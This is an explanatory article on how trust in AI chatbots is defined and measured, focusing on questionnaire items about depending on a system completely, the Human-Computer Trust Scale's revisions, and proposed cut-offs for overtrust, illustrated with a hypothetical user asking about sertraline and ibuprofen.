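# Depending Completely on AI Chatbots: How Trust Scales Measure It and When Reliance Exceeds Reliability

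## What trust, reliance and dependence mean for a chatbot user

Trust in a chatbot is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to its output because she expects the output to serve her goal. Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Some include a statement that the user could depend on the system completely, and researchers count agreement as more trust. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. People ask them about almost any subject, including some where a wrong answer does harm. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

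Suppose Nora, who takes the antidepressant sertraline, hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. It replies that taking both for a few days should be fine. Nora doesn't know enough pharmacology to judge the answer. According to Patient.info's *Can I take Sertraline and Ibuprofen together?*, the combination raises the risk of internal bleeding, particularly in the stomach or gut. The site advises speaking to a doctor or pharmacist first and says paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller. Many people take the two drugs together without trouble, though, so Nora will probably come to no harm and will probably conclude that the chatbot was right.

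In everyday speech, saying that Nora "trusts" or "depends on" the chatbot can mean several things. Her trust is an attitude, which she has before she touches the packet. Her reliance is what she does because of the answer, whether she swallows the tablet or leaves it. Reliability belongs to the chatbot and is how often its output is correct for the kind of question she asked. For example, *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini on four patient questions about each of 20 oral cancer drugs. Those figures apply to the versions and questions tested and are weak evidence of how reliable a chatbot is about painkillers. Complete dependence is narrower than reliance and means acting on the output without checking it and without another source or skill to fall back on.

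Trust and reliance don't always go together. Nora may trust the chatbot's advice to take ibuprofen but take paracetamol because that is what she has in the drawer. Or she may distrust the advice and follow it anyway because it is two in the morning and her back hurts. In *Why we believe chatbots*, Jaidka and Cai (2026) cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. They take heavy use as a sign of convenience more than of confidence.

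### Willingness, attitude and action

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", and much later work on trust starts from this definition. A person who trusts is willing to be vulnerable because she expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to her, and she remains willing whether or not she can monitor or control them. To be vulnerable, she must have something to lose. Trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, whether or not she actually takes it.

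Two of the distinctions Mayer and colleagues drew between trust and related concepts apply well to chatbots. The first is that predictability is not enough for trust. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him enough to bring it. A chatbot that always gives a confident answer is predictable in the same way. The second is that trust differs from confidence, because a person who is merely confident has not considered that things could go wrong. If Nora has never considered that a chatbot might be wrong about medicines, she has confidence in it but, by this definition, does not yet trust it. A questionnaire may well record the same high agreement whether she has trust or only confidence.

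The definition also assumes that the trusting person sees the trusted party as acting toward her of its own will. This fits trust in a colleague, but it fits trust in a chatbot only to the extent that the user sees the chatbot that way.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of machines, drops this requirement. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. It places trust in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Nora believes that the chatbot has been right before, so she has a favourable attitude to its advice and intends to take the ibuprofen, but she can't because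 the packet is empty.

On this scheme, the 1995 definition describes an intention, which comes one step after an attitude. Lee and See separated the two for a practical reason. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what a person intends and does, so a researcher who calls the intention or the act "trust" can no longer distinguish those influences from trust. In their account, trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Some studies of AI advice therefore record both behavior and subjective judgment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, measured how often participants used an AI system's predictions and, separately, their subjective reliance on it.

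### Calibration and resolution

More trust is not always better, because people can trust a system more than its capabilities justify. Lee and See call the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities *calibration*. Their diagram plots trust against capability, with a diagonal line for good calibration, overtrust above it and distrust below it.

Trust is an attitude and more than a percentage, but to compare it with a chatbot's accuracy, we can represent Nora's trust as the share of answers she expects to be correct. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 80 of every 100 questions about combining medicines. If Nora expects 80 correct answers, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 98, she overtrusts the chatbot by 18 points, and if she expects 50, she distrusts it by 30.

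*Resolution* is how finely Nora's trust follows differences in the chatbot's capability. Suppose the 80% is an average. The chatbot is right 96% of the time about common pairs of drugs and 64% of the time about rare ones, and she asks equally often about each. Nora expects 81% for the common pairs and 79% for the rare ones. Her average is exactly right, but her expectations differ by only 2 points while the chatbot's accuracy differs by 32. She is therefore too suspicious of its answers about common pairs and too ready to act on its answers about rare ones. With good resolution, she would expect about 96% and 64%.

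Lee and See add *specificity*, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. Specific trust is hard to form in a chatbot because the same text box takes questions about commas and questions about bleeding risk. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such generality can create an illusion of competence at everything. A questionnaire that asks about "the chatbot" combines trust in all these uses into one answer.

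### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, gave the two failures of reliance their standard names. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they said false alarms commonly cause. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

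Writers on chatbots usually speak of over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or accepting output more readily than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An act can meet one part of this definition without meeting the other. If a chatbot is often wrong about tablets and Nora accepts its correct answer about hers without thinking, she has accepted nothing false, but she has accepted the answer too readily. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's wrong answer in a reference book that contains the same error, and then accepts it, has accepted something false after taking reasonable care. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing measures focus mainly on outcomes and so cannot distinguish active, reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

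Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have helped. If the chatbot had warned Nora about stomach bleeding and she had dismissed the warning because it came from a chatbot, she would have under-relied on it and run the same risk.

Heavy use alone does not amount to over-reliance. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that the software engineers it studied generally kept their judgement when evaluating a model's output, but increasingly went to the model for information before documentation or colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, from *overdependence*, a pattern in which a person substitutes the system for her own judgement and learning; either can occur without the other.

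### When the user can check

A chatbot's answer gives a user little help in deciding whether to believe it, because of how the model generates text. The model takes the text so far, including Nora's question, and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training on large amounts of text set those probabilities, and further training shifted them toward answers that people find helpful and polite. Some chatbots first retrieve documents and add them to the text that the model continues. But the basic procedure has no separate step for checking facts, so a sentence well supported by medical literature and one that only resembles that literature can sound equally confident. Jaidka and Cai point out that if a user asks for reasons, the explanation is more output from the same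 model and may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. Citations can also mislead, since some systems add sources after writing the text, and the sources may not match it.

So Nora has to look outside the answer to find out if it is correct. Whether she can depends on how much time, money or expertise that takes.

Checking a chatbot's answer sometimes takes almost no effort. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it on figures whose total she already knows.

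Her question about ibuprofen is different. She can look up the general case on a health website in a couple of minutes, but whether the combination is safe for her, given her history and other medicines, is a question for a professional. Ireland's health service, the HSE, advises people in *Taking sertraline with other medicines* to talk to a GP or pharmacist if they also take other antidepressants or drugs that affect the heartbeat. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But among people who had used AI for health, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. These obstacles can also keep people from checking a chatbot's answer with a professional.

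Sometimes no check is possible. Nora may be somewhere remote, unable to reach anyone who knows the answer, or she may lack the knowledge to understand what a check turns up. Some questions have no agreed answer to check against, and Ibrahim and colleagues include life choices and ethical judgements among these.

Complete dependence can happen in any of these situations, but it differs in each. With the spreadsheet formula, it is a lazy choice, because the user could check the formula. Where no check exists, the user can avoid it only by not using the answer.

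In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 44% of American adults were not too confident, or not at all confident, that they could tell whether health information from AI chatbots was true or false. Among monthly users, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of other adults. These are self-ratings, and the poll did not test whether the more confident people were better at telling true information from false.

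### Trust as doing without a check

Jaidka and Cai propose defining trust in a chatbot as "a user's willingness to accept and act on its outputs ...". The inability to monitor the other party was a side condition in the 1995 definition but is central to this one. This makes vulnerability concrete enough for researchers to ask about, for example by asking whether a user would take a tablet on a chatbot's advice without looking it up.

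The proposal also changes calibration. Lee and See wanted trust to match capability, whereas Jaidka and Cai want it to match both the accuracy of the outputs and how far the user can verify them. Two chatbots with the same error rate may therefore deserve different levels of trust if Nora can trace the answers of only one.

Defining trust as a willingness to act has a drawback. Lee and See would class that willingness as an intention, though Jaidka and Cai call it an attitude, and it can depend on time pressure and a lack of alternatives, which Lee and See had kept out of trust. At two in the morning, Nora may be willing to act on the chatbot's answer without checking it simply because every pharmacy is shut. By this definition she trusts the chatbot, though she may privately expect it to be wrong one time in three. A pharmacist who thinks highly of the same chatbot but looks up every dose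 counts as distrustful. The definition also brings full trust very close to complete dependence. They still differ because a person can be willing to act without having done so, and because someone who would skip the check may have a pharmacist to call if she changes her mind.

### How a questionnaire turns trust into a number

A *Likert item* is a statement with an ordered set of answers, often five, from "strongly disagree" (scored 1) to "strongly agree" (scored 5). A *dependence item* states that the user can depend on, or always rely on, a system. Questionnaires use several items because any single one is an unreliable measure. A group of items meant to measure one component of trust is a *subscale*. The *scale score* is commonly the mean of all the answers. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has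 nine items covering four components and whose trust score is the mean of the nine answers.

Agreeing with some statements, such as one that using the system is risky, indicates less trust. Researchers have to reverse the answers to these statements before averaging so that a higher score means more trust. On a five-point item, they subtract the answer from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1.

Suppose a questionnaire has two items each on competence, good intentions and risk. Nora answers 5 and 5 on competence, 4 and 4 on good intentions, and 5 and 4 on risk, which are reverse-scored as 1 and 2. Her subscale means are 5, 4 and 1.5, and her scale score is 21 divided by 6, or 3.5. Someone whose answers alternate between 3 and 4 after reverse-scoring also scores 3.5. The scale score therefore doesn't distinguish Nora, who thinks the chatbot is highly competent but dangerous to use, from someone who has no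 strong view of it.

The score also doesn't measure the system's reliability. A mean of 4.8 could be well calibrated if the system is almost never wrong, but it would be gross overtrust if the system is wrong half the time. In surveys on facial recognition and biometric payment, Beltrão and colleagues also asked participants to choose one of seven descriptions of their trust. They treated the highest, "I trust it completely", as a sign of possible overtrust, and argued that trust should generally be moderate to high.

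## The "depend on it completely" items of the Human-Computer Trust Scale

Three of the twelve statements in the original Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS) of 2019 were about dependence: that the user could depend on a system completely, could always rely on it and could trust the information it presented. The third is milder, but researchers have kept it with the other two. They have since moved the three statements from one component of trust to another, softened them and finally left them out. The nine statements that Beltrão and colleagues used in their surveys on facial recognition and biometric payment include none about dependence. Two studies that both report an HCTS score may therefore have measured different things.

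### Building the 2019 scale

Gulati, Sousa and Lamas (2019), in *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale*, wanted to measure how much users are willing to trust systems that work like black boxes. They thought earlier attempts to quantify trust were too narrow or not empirically thorough enough. They ran two studies, with 118 and 183 participants, to test whether people answered the items consistently and whether the questionnaire measured trust.

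They also claimed to be the first to study trust through design fiction and future scenarios. In design fiction, researchers present an imagined technology as though it existed and ask people to react to it. This is a poor setting for a statement about complete dependence, because participants have never seen the imagined system make a mistake. The system also has no real error rate, so nobody can judge whether a participant agrees too strongly. The method is better suited to learning what people want from a product before anyone builds it.

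The questionnaire came from earlier work on a model of trust in technology. Sousa and Kalju (2022), in *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer Trust Scale*, describe a literature review across several disciplines, a study that collected the words people use for trust, and design sessions and interviews with users. Researchers then applied the model in separate studies of Apple's voice assistant Siri, Estonian electronic voting, futuristic scenarios and robots. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, report that the developers combined two early components, willingness and honesty, into perceived risk and removed structural assurance, the belief that laws, contracts or physical safeguards protect the user.

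That left four components. Perceived risk is how likely the user thinks something is to go wrong, and how much the consequences worry her. Benevolence is her belief that the system will act in her interest and help her when she needs it. Competence is her belief that the system has the functions she wants and does its job well. Researchers have defined the fourth component, reciprocity, in conflicting ways.

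### Dependence as a part of reciprocity

Two later papers list the original statements by component, and both put the three dependence statements under reciprocity.

For *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), Reinders, Butler and Marriott built talking 3D-printed models of the Egyptian pyramids and a Saturn V rocket for people who are blind or have low vision. Twelve participants each tried one model with a lively, humanlike manner and one without, then rated both on the scale's twelve items. The difference in trust was inconclusive, which is unsurprising with so few people.

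Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, adapted the scale to AI chatbots and tried it on 122 people in the United States. Their version has eleven items, two on competence and three on each of the other components.

One piece of evidence against this placement is that *Exploring Plural Perspectives in Self-Tracking Technologies* (2024) describes the twelve questions as forming five subscales, with reciprocity and trust as separate ones. In the statistical model behind the questionnaire, the components predict an outcome that is also called trust, and the count of five may include that outcome. The two item-by-item lists are better evidence than a one-line description, so the dependence statements very probably counted as reciprocity in the twelve-item form. The wording is older than the scale. Sousa and Kalju trace the competence and reciprocity measures to work by McKnight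 and colleagues, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* credits McKnight with a very similar "I can always rely on" statement.

Tolsdorf and colleagues tested whether the statements, regardless of their label, belong together when applied to chatbots. They used exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Each item receives a *loading* on each group, or factor. A loading near 1 means the item belongs strongly to the group, and the researchers treated loadings below 0.4 as weak.

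The three dependence statements did fall into one group, with loadings of 0.75 for "depend on them completely", 0.66 for "always rely on" and 0.55 for "trust the information". A fourth statement, that chatbots have all the functionalities the user would expect, joined them with a loading of 0.63, although it is meant to measure competence. The other competence statement, that chatbots are competent and effective, stood almost alone with a loading of 0.97.

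Tolsdorf and colleagues found support for only three components instead of the original four. People who said they could depend on a chatbot completely seem to have meant something close to "it does what I expect", which has little to do with give-and-take. The sample was small and came from one online panel, so another sample might group the items differently. Tolsdorf and colleagues still called the HCTS the most rigorous approach to measuring trust in AI so far, because researchers commonly use questionnaires they made up or adapted themselves.

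### Dependence as trust itself

In 2022, Sousa and Kalju used the HCTS to study trust in HOIA, Estonia's contact-tracing app, which warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19. They moved the three dependence statements to a component called general trust and placed two new statements under reciprocity. The new statements were that the user expects a knowledgeable and meaningful response when she shares something with HOIA, and that she believes she will get an answer. The study's 78 respondents answered on a seven-point scale.

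The wording of the three older statements stayed close to what Tolsdorf and colleagues used for chatbots. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas changed it more in 2025:

| | AI chatbots | HOIA app, 2022 | Facial recognition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depending | "I think I would be able to depend on them completely" | "I feel I can depend on it completely" | No such statement |
| Relying | "I can always rely on AI chatbots for the things I use them for" | "I can always rely on HOIA for guidance and assistance" | "I can rely on" the system for law enforcement |
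| Trusting the output | "I can trust the information presented to me" | "I can trust the information presented to me" | "I can trust the outcomes" |
| Component | Reciprocity | General trust | Trust, as an outcome |

The statements on HOIA were fairly consistent with one another. The loadings on general trust were 0.822 for depending completely, 0.692 for always relying and 0.843 for trusting the information. The two new reciprocity items had loadings of 0.898 and 0.860.

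In the twelve-item form, the dependence statements measure one of four components of trust. In the HOIA study, they instead measure general trust, which the other components are supposed to explain, so agreeing that one can depend on the app completely becomes a large part of what "trust" means.

Sousa and Kalju estimated how strongly each component predicts general trust. A *path coefficient* gives the change in general trust, in standard deviations, when a component rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient was 0.495 for competence, −0.287 for perceived risk and 0.195 for reciprocity. For benevolence it was 0.062, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Together the four components accounted for about 81% of the variation in general trust.

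Part of that high figure probably reflects overlap between the questions. A common test of whether two components are distinct checks that the correlation between them is lower than a measure of how well each one captures its own items. General trust scored 0.789 on that measure, but its correlation with competence was 0.843. Sousa and Kalju report that the scale passed the test, but by their own numbers general trust fails it against competence. As with the chatbot users, statements about complete dependence were hard to separate from statements that the system works.

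Nearly half of the respondents who rated whether they could depend on HOIA completely had never used it. Seventeen had never downloaded the app, and another twenty had downloaded it but never opened it. They knew it only from the official explanatory video, which everyone was shown, or from what they had heard.

Sousa and Kalju tested 16 items and kept 13. The three they dropped may be the benevolence items, since there were also three of those and benevolence predicted nothing. If so, the final scale still measures a user's readiness to depend completely on the app but no longer measures her belief that it means her well.

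### Dropping the dependence statements

By contrast, the version of the *Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS)* in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has only nine items, in three components: perceived risk, competence and benevolence. Removing the three reciprocity items from the original twelve would leave nine, so this is probably how the dependence statements first disappeared. The entry also describes trust as confidence that a product will behave as intended, although Mayer and colleagues had distinguished trust from confidence.

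In 2025, Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas brought back structural assurance because they thought the scale had a gap when applied to AI. They tested eleven items with 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia, who watched a two-minute video about facial recognition by the police. Three further items measured trust as an outcome, including the statement that the respondent can rely on such systems for law enforcement.

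This is much weaker than the older wording because it names a purpose and omits "always" and "completely". A person can agree with it and still want an officer to check every match before anyone makes an arrest. Agreeing that one can depend on the system completely means giving up that check, at least if taken literally.

The researchers removed two of the eleven items because they had low loadings in some countries. One stated that the system has all the functionalities the respondent would expect. The other stated that she must be cautious when using the system, and it performed worst in Mongolia and Malaysia. Removing the caution item was statistically sound, but the loss matters because, of all the risk items, it came closest to measuring whether a user would check what a system tells her.

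The nine remaining items make up the 2026 questionnaire. Two concern competence, two perceived risk, three benevolence and two structural assurance. None concerns reciprocity, complete dependence or caution. If Nora stopped checking what the chatbot tells her about her medicines, but her opinion of its competence, intentions, risks and legal safeguards stayed the same, her trust score would not change.

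### Two meanings of reciprocity

Sousa and Kalju define reciprocity as "the degree to which an individual sees oneself as a part of a group". They link it to mutual benefit, a sense of belonging and give-and-take, and to the idea that people treat computers as social actors. This makes some sense for a contact-tracing app like HOIA, which could warn Nora only if other people used it and reported their infections. By using it, she would help to warn them too.

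However, their two reciprocity items don't match this definition very well. Neither mentions a group, and both are about getting something back from the app.

The items fit better with the definition of reciprocity in a trial of a chatbot for breast cancer screening. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) define reciprocity as the user's expectation that the technology will respond knowledgeably to her needs. Black women in the United States aged 40 to 74 each saw one of five versions of a chatbot that invited them to schedule a mammogram. Four versions had the persona of a Black woman, who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and spoke either directly or politely. The fifth had no persona and gave only factual information. The polite doctor did best on both trust and intention to use the chatbot, compared with the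 version without a persona.

Langevin and colleagues measured trust with seven of the twelve HCTS items, chosen to cover all four components. They left out items that resembled others or made little sense for a static interface, since the women watched animated images of a conversation instead of having one themselves. The researchers had scripted the dialogue with community members to avoid the misinformation and bias that a language model might produce.

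Neither definition fits a statement about complete dependence well. If Nora depends on a chatbot completely, it doesn't follow that the chatbot depends on her, or that she feels part of anything. Sousa and Kalju make an argument that could connect dependence with give-and-take. They describe a symbiosis in which people depend on what systems can do and systems depend on people's data. This is true of contact tracing and to some extent of chatbots, whose makers may learn from users' conversations. But "I can depend on it completely" covers only the user's side of that exchange. Someone who gives the system nothing, and prefers it that way, can agree just as strongly.

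Expecting a knowledgeable response comes closer, and it fits the statement about trusting the information fairly well. But a person can expect a good answer without depending on it completely, like the pharmacist who looks up every dose. Nora, at two in the morning, may depend on the answer without expecting it to be good.

The newer items have a different problem with chatbots. Almost anyone would agree that they will get an answer if they share something with a chatbot, because it nearly always replies. That statement could distinguish people who thought the HOIA app worked from those who didn't, but a chatbot user could strongly agree with it while believing that half the answers are wrong.

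The label "reciprocity" matters because designers act on it. Suppose a company gives the twelve-item form to its chatbot's users and finds a low reciprocity score. If the company takes reciprocity to mean give-and-take, it might make the chatbot chattier and more personal. But the users may only have meant that they would not depend on the chatbot completely, and they may be right not to.

### Scoring complete dependence

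Suppose Nora fills in the twelve-item form on a five-point scale. After reverse-scoring, her nine answers on risk, benevolence and competence add up to 30. She answers 3, the neutral option, to each of the three dependence statements. This brings her total to 39, and dividing by 12 gives a trust score of 3.25.

A month later, the chatbot has answered several more of her questions, and she has noticed no problems. She now answers 5 to all three dependence statements and leaves her other answers unchanged. Her total rises to 45, and her score rises by 0.5 to 3.75. Her reciprocity score goes from the midpoint to the maximum. The chatbot may be no more accurate than before, and she may have missed some of its mistakes.

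More agreement always raises the trust score, even when the trust is unwarranted. A user who would never check an answer about bleeding risk gets the highest possible score on these items, above a user who disagrees because she knows that chatbots sometimes make things up. The words "always" and "completely" make this worse, since a user who takes them literally should not fully agree about any system that makes errors.

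Some users may have good reasons to agree strongly. The chatbot version of the item asks users whether they can always rely on chatbots "for the things I use them for", so someone who only asks for help with commas might strongly agree and be nearly right.

The developers had an understandable reason to treat more trust as better, because when people are reluctant to use a new technology, its designers need to overcome low trust. A press release from Tallinn University (2020) about Gulati's doctoral thesis quotes him as saying that researchers could measure trust in contact-tracing apps and, if it was low, use the results to design them better. The breast-screening trial follows the same logic. Its chatbot sent scripted messages that people had reviewed, and its purpose was to get women to book a mammogram, so greater trust was unlikely to lead them to act on an invented answer. That risk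 is higher with a chatbot that composes a new reply to every medical question.

Changing the items also changes how much an opinion about dependence can affect the score. Changing the answer to one dependence statement from 3 to 5 raises the mean by 0.17 on a twelve-item form and by 0.29 on a seven-item form that keeps the statement. The nine-item form of 2026 omits the statement, so it can't affect the mean there. Readers therefore can't compare a 3.8 on one form with a 3.8 on another.

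### A cut-off for overtrust

By 2026, Beltrão and colleagues no longer thought a higher score was always better, so they proposed a range of adequate scores, with undertrust below it and overtrust above it. They argued that encouraging trust had once been crucial for getting people to adopt technology, but that researchers now also had to deal with overreliance and excessive trust.

Beltrão and colleagues borrowed the method from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. To make its scores easier to interpret, researchers had asked people to rate the same systems with words such as "poor" and "excellent", then matched the words to scores. Beltrão and colleagues did the same for trust, using seven labels that ranged from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

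They combined seven surveys on police facial recognition, with 711 participants, and five on biometric payment, with 227. In the larger dataset, the groups who chose the seven labels had clearly different average scores. In the smaller one, some neighbouring groups did not. Beltrão and colleagues merged neighbouring labels in two rounds until every remaining group differed from the others in both datasets, which left four labels. Slightly fewer people appear in the final comparison than took part:

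| Label after merging | Mean score, facial recognition | Mean score, biometric payment |
|---|---|---|
| I completely do not trust it | 1.98 (50 people) | 2.28 (21 people) |
| I am not sure if I trust it | 2.79 (187 people) | 2.81 (61 people) |
| I trust it moderately | 3.12 (281 people) | 3.11 (73 people) |
| I trust it completely | 3.68 (181 people) | 3.67 (62 people) |

They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for each group's mean, a range that indicates how precisely the survey estimated it. Averaged over the two datasets, the interval for the "completely do not trust" group ended at 2.28, and the interval for the "trust completely" group began at 3.60. They used these two values, with some rounding, as the boundaries, so a score of 2.30 or less counts as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust.

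The meaning of "completely" is a little unclear after the merging. Because only neighbouring groups merged, the people who chose "I mostly trust it" must have ended up in either the "moderately" group or the "completely" group. The "completely" group seems more likely, because it contains about a quarter of the participants in each dataset, which would be a lot of people to claim complete trust in police facial recognition, and its average score is far below 5. If so, the cut-off for overtrust is based partly on people who said they mostly trusted the system, even though Beltrão and colleagues had named "mostly" as one of the two labels for an appropriate level of trust.

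If "mostly" were counted the other way, people who said outright that they trusted a system completely would average only about 3.7, barely above the cutoff.

Either way, the boundary separates the groups poorly. A confidence interval for a mean shows where a group's average probably lies, but individual scores spread much more widely. In the facial recognition data, the scores of the "completely" group have a standard deviation of about 0.54, calculated from the group's standard error and size. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 45% of that group scored 3.60 or less and so count as having adequate trust. By the same calculation, about one in six of those who trusted the system "moderately" count as overtrusting it. The lower boundary has the same weakness. In the payment data, the people who completely distrusted the system averaged 2.28, so about half of them probably fall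 in the adequate range or right next to it.

The overtrust line also depends on how many people took part. Ten times as many participants would have narrowed the confidence interval and moved the line up towards 3.7, even with no change in how people felt about the technology.

A more basic problem is that nobody measured how reliable either system was. Participants watched a two-to-four-minute video and imagined that their country had introduced the technology. Beltrão and colleagues cite Lee and See's account of calibration, but comparing questionnaire scores with labels for trust only compares one attitude with another. It can show that people with high scores also say they trust the system a lot, but not that they trust it too much.

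Neither set of surveys covered chatbots, but two hypothetical users show how the ranges would work for them. Sam uses a chatbot only to correct his punctuation, which it does almost perfectly. He agrees with every favourable statement and disagrees that using it is risky, so each of his nine answers counts as a 4 and his score of 4.0 is classed as overtrust. Nora thinks her chatbot is highly competent and has her interests at heart, and gives it a 5 on all five of those statements. She also strongly agrees that using it is risky and strongly disagrees that the law protects her, which adds four answers of 1. Her total is 29 and her score is 3.22, which is well within the adequate range even if she follows the chatbot's advice on every medication she takes.

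Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that their two technologies are technically similar and far from representative, and that setting the thresholds involved considerable subjective judgement. They did not test whether the scale works the same way for both technologies. They also noticed that scores clustered around 3, the midpoint, and wondered whether a neutral answer reflects moderate trust or disengagement from the question. They describe the labels at the two ends as indications of undertrust and overtrust, not markers of behaviour. They advise treating the ranges as a starting point and looking at the separate components as well. In Nora's case, that means noticing that she scored 5 for competence and 1 for risk after reverse-scoring, then finding out whether she checks what the chatbot tells her.

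## How other questionnaires treat full reliance

On the HCTS, users say whether they agree that they can depend on a system "completely". Some other questionnaires offer "completely" as an answer choice, or omit it and ask whether the system itself is dependable. Several recent ones count strong reliance as a sign of dependency, so an answer that raises a user's trust score on one questionnaire can raise her dependency score on another.

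### Wording strong reliance

Muir studied people who operated automatic controllers in the 1980s. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduces her four-question questionnaire. On a scale from 1, "not at all", to 10, "completely", users rate how far they can predict the system's behaviour, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. Someone who trusts a system a great deal but not completely can answer 8. The HCTS statement has no such clear option. A user who merely agrees that she can depend on a chatbot completely may mean that she can depend on it a lot, or that she is fairly sure she can depend on it completely.

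Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, also put "completely" at the end of the answer scale. Their eight-item questionnaire, the PT-LLM-8, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust the chatbot they use most to be accurate, private, fair, safe, consistent across topics, clear about how it produces its answers, responsive to feedback and compliant with the law. In a British sample of 752, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90. Yankouskaya and colleagues intend the score to capture what people think of the system's qualities rather than their willingness to rely on it, but every statement begins with "I trust my primary LLM will", which blurs the distinction a little.

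Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire, also called the Human-Computer Trust scale, is older than the HCTS and quite different from it. They wrote it for AI systems that help people make decisions, with 25 items in five groups: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One faith item is about believing the system's advice "even when I don't know for certain that it is correct", which is close to Jaidka and Cai's idea of trust as not checking. Another is about feeling certain that the system will solve a difficult problem despite having no reason to expect it to. Lee and See would call that poor calibration, but agreeing with the item counts as more trust. According to Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers often average all 25 items into one trust score. Faith and attachment then make up two fifths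 of that score.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury, also in 2000, published twelve statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Two of them are "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable". These describe the system, without the word "always", and don't cover what the user does, so Nora could rate a chatbot as dependable and still ring a pharmacist about ibuprofen.

The questionnaire that McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar wrote for online commerce in 2002 includes willingness to depend, which concerns what the user would do. A later questionnaire on GPS by Chien and colleagues has similar statements, including that the user would feel comfortable depending on GPS information when a problem comes up and that she can always rely on GPS. A reverse-scored version might state that she would hesitate to depend on it. Agreeing would then lower her trust score, although the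 system's error rate may justify hesitation.

| Questionnaire | Sample item | What the item describes |
|---|---|---|
| Muir | "To what extent can you count on the system to do its job?" | The user's expectation, up to "completely" |
| Madsen and Gregor | "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct" | Belief in advice that looks odd |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | "The system is dependable" | A quality of the system |
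| McKnight and colleagues | "I can always rely on" it | Willingness to depend |
| PT-LLM-8 | Trust that it will give "factually accurate and reliable" information | A judgement of the system, up to "completely" |

### Trust and distrust on the Jian scale

Kohn and colleagues found that researchers on trust in automation used the Jian scale more often than any other questionnaire with a cited source. Seven of its twelve statements are favourable and five are unfavourable, such as that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it. Jian and colleagues found that people's ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, where −1 would mean exact opposites. They concluded that distrust was the low end of trust. Researchers who follow them reverse-score the five unfavourable items and average all twelve.

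Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. Each of 1,485 people in the United States watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video.

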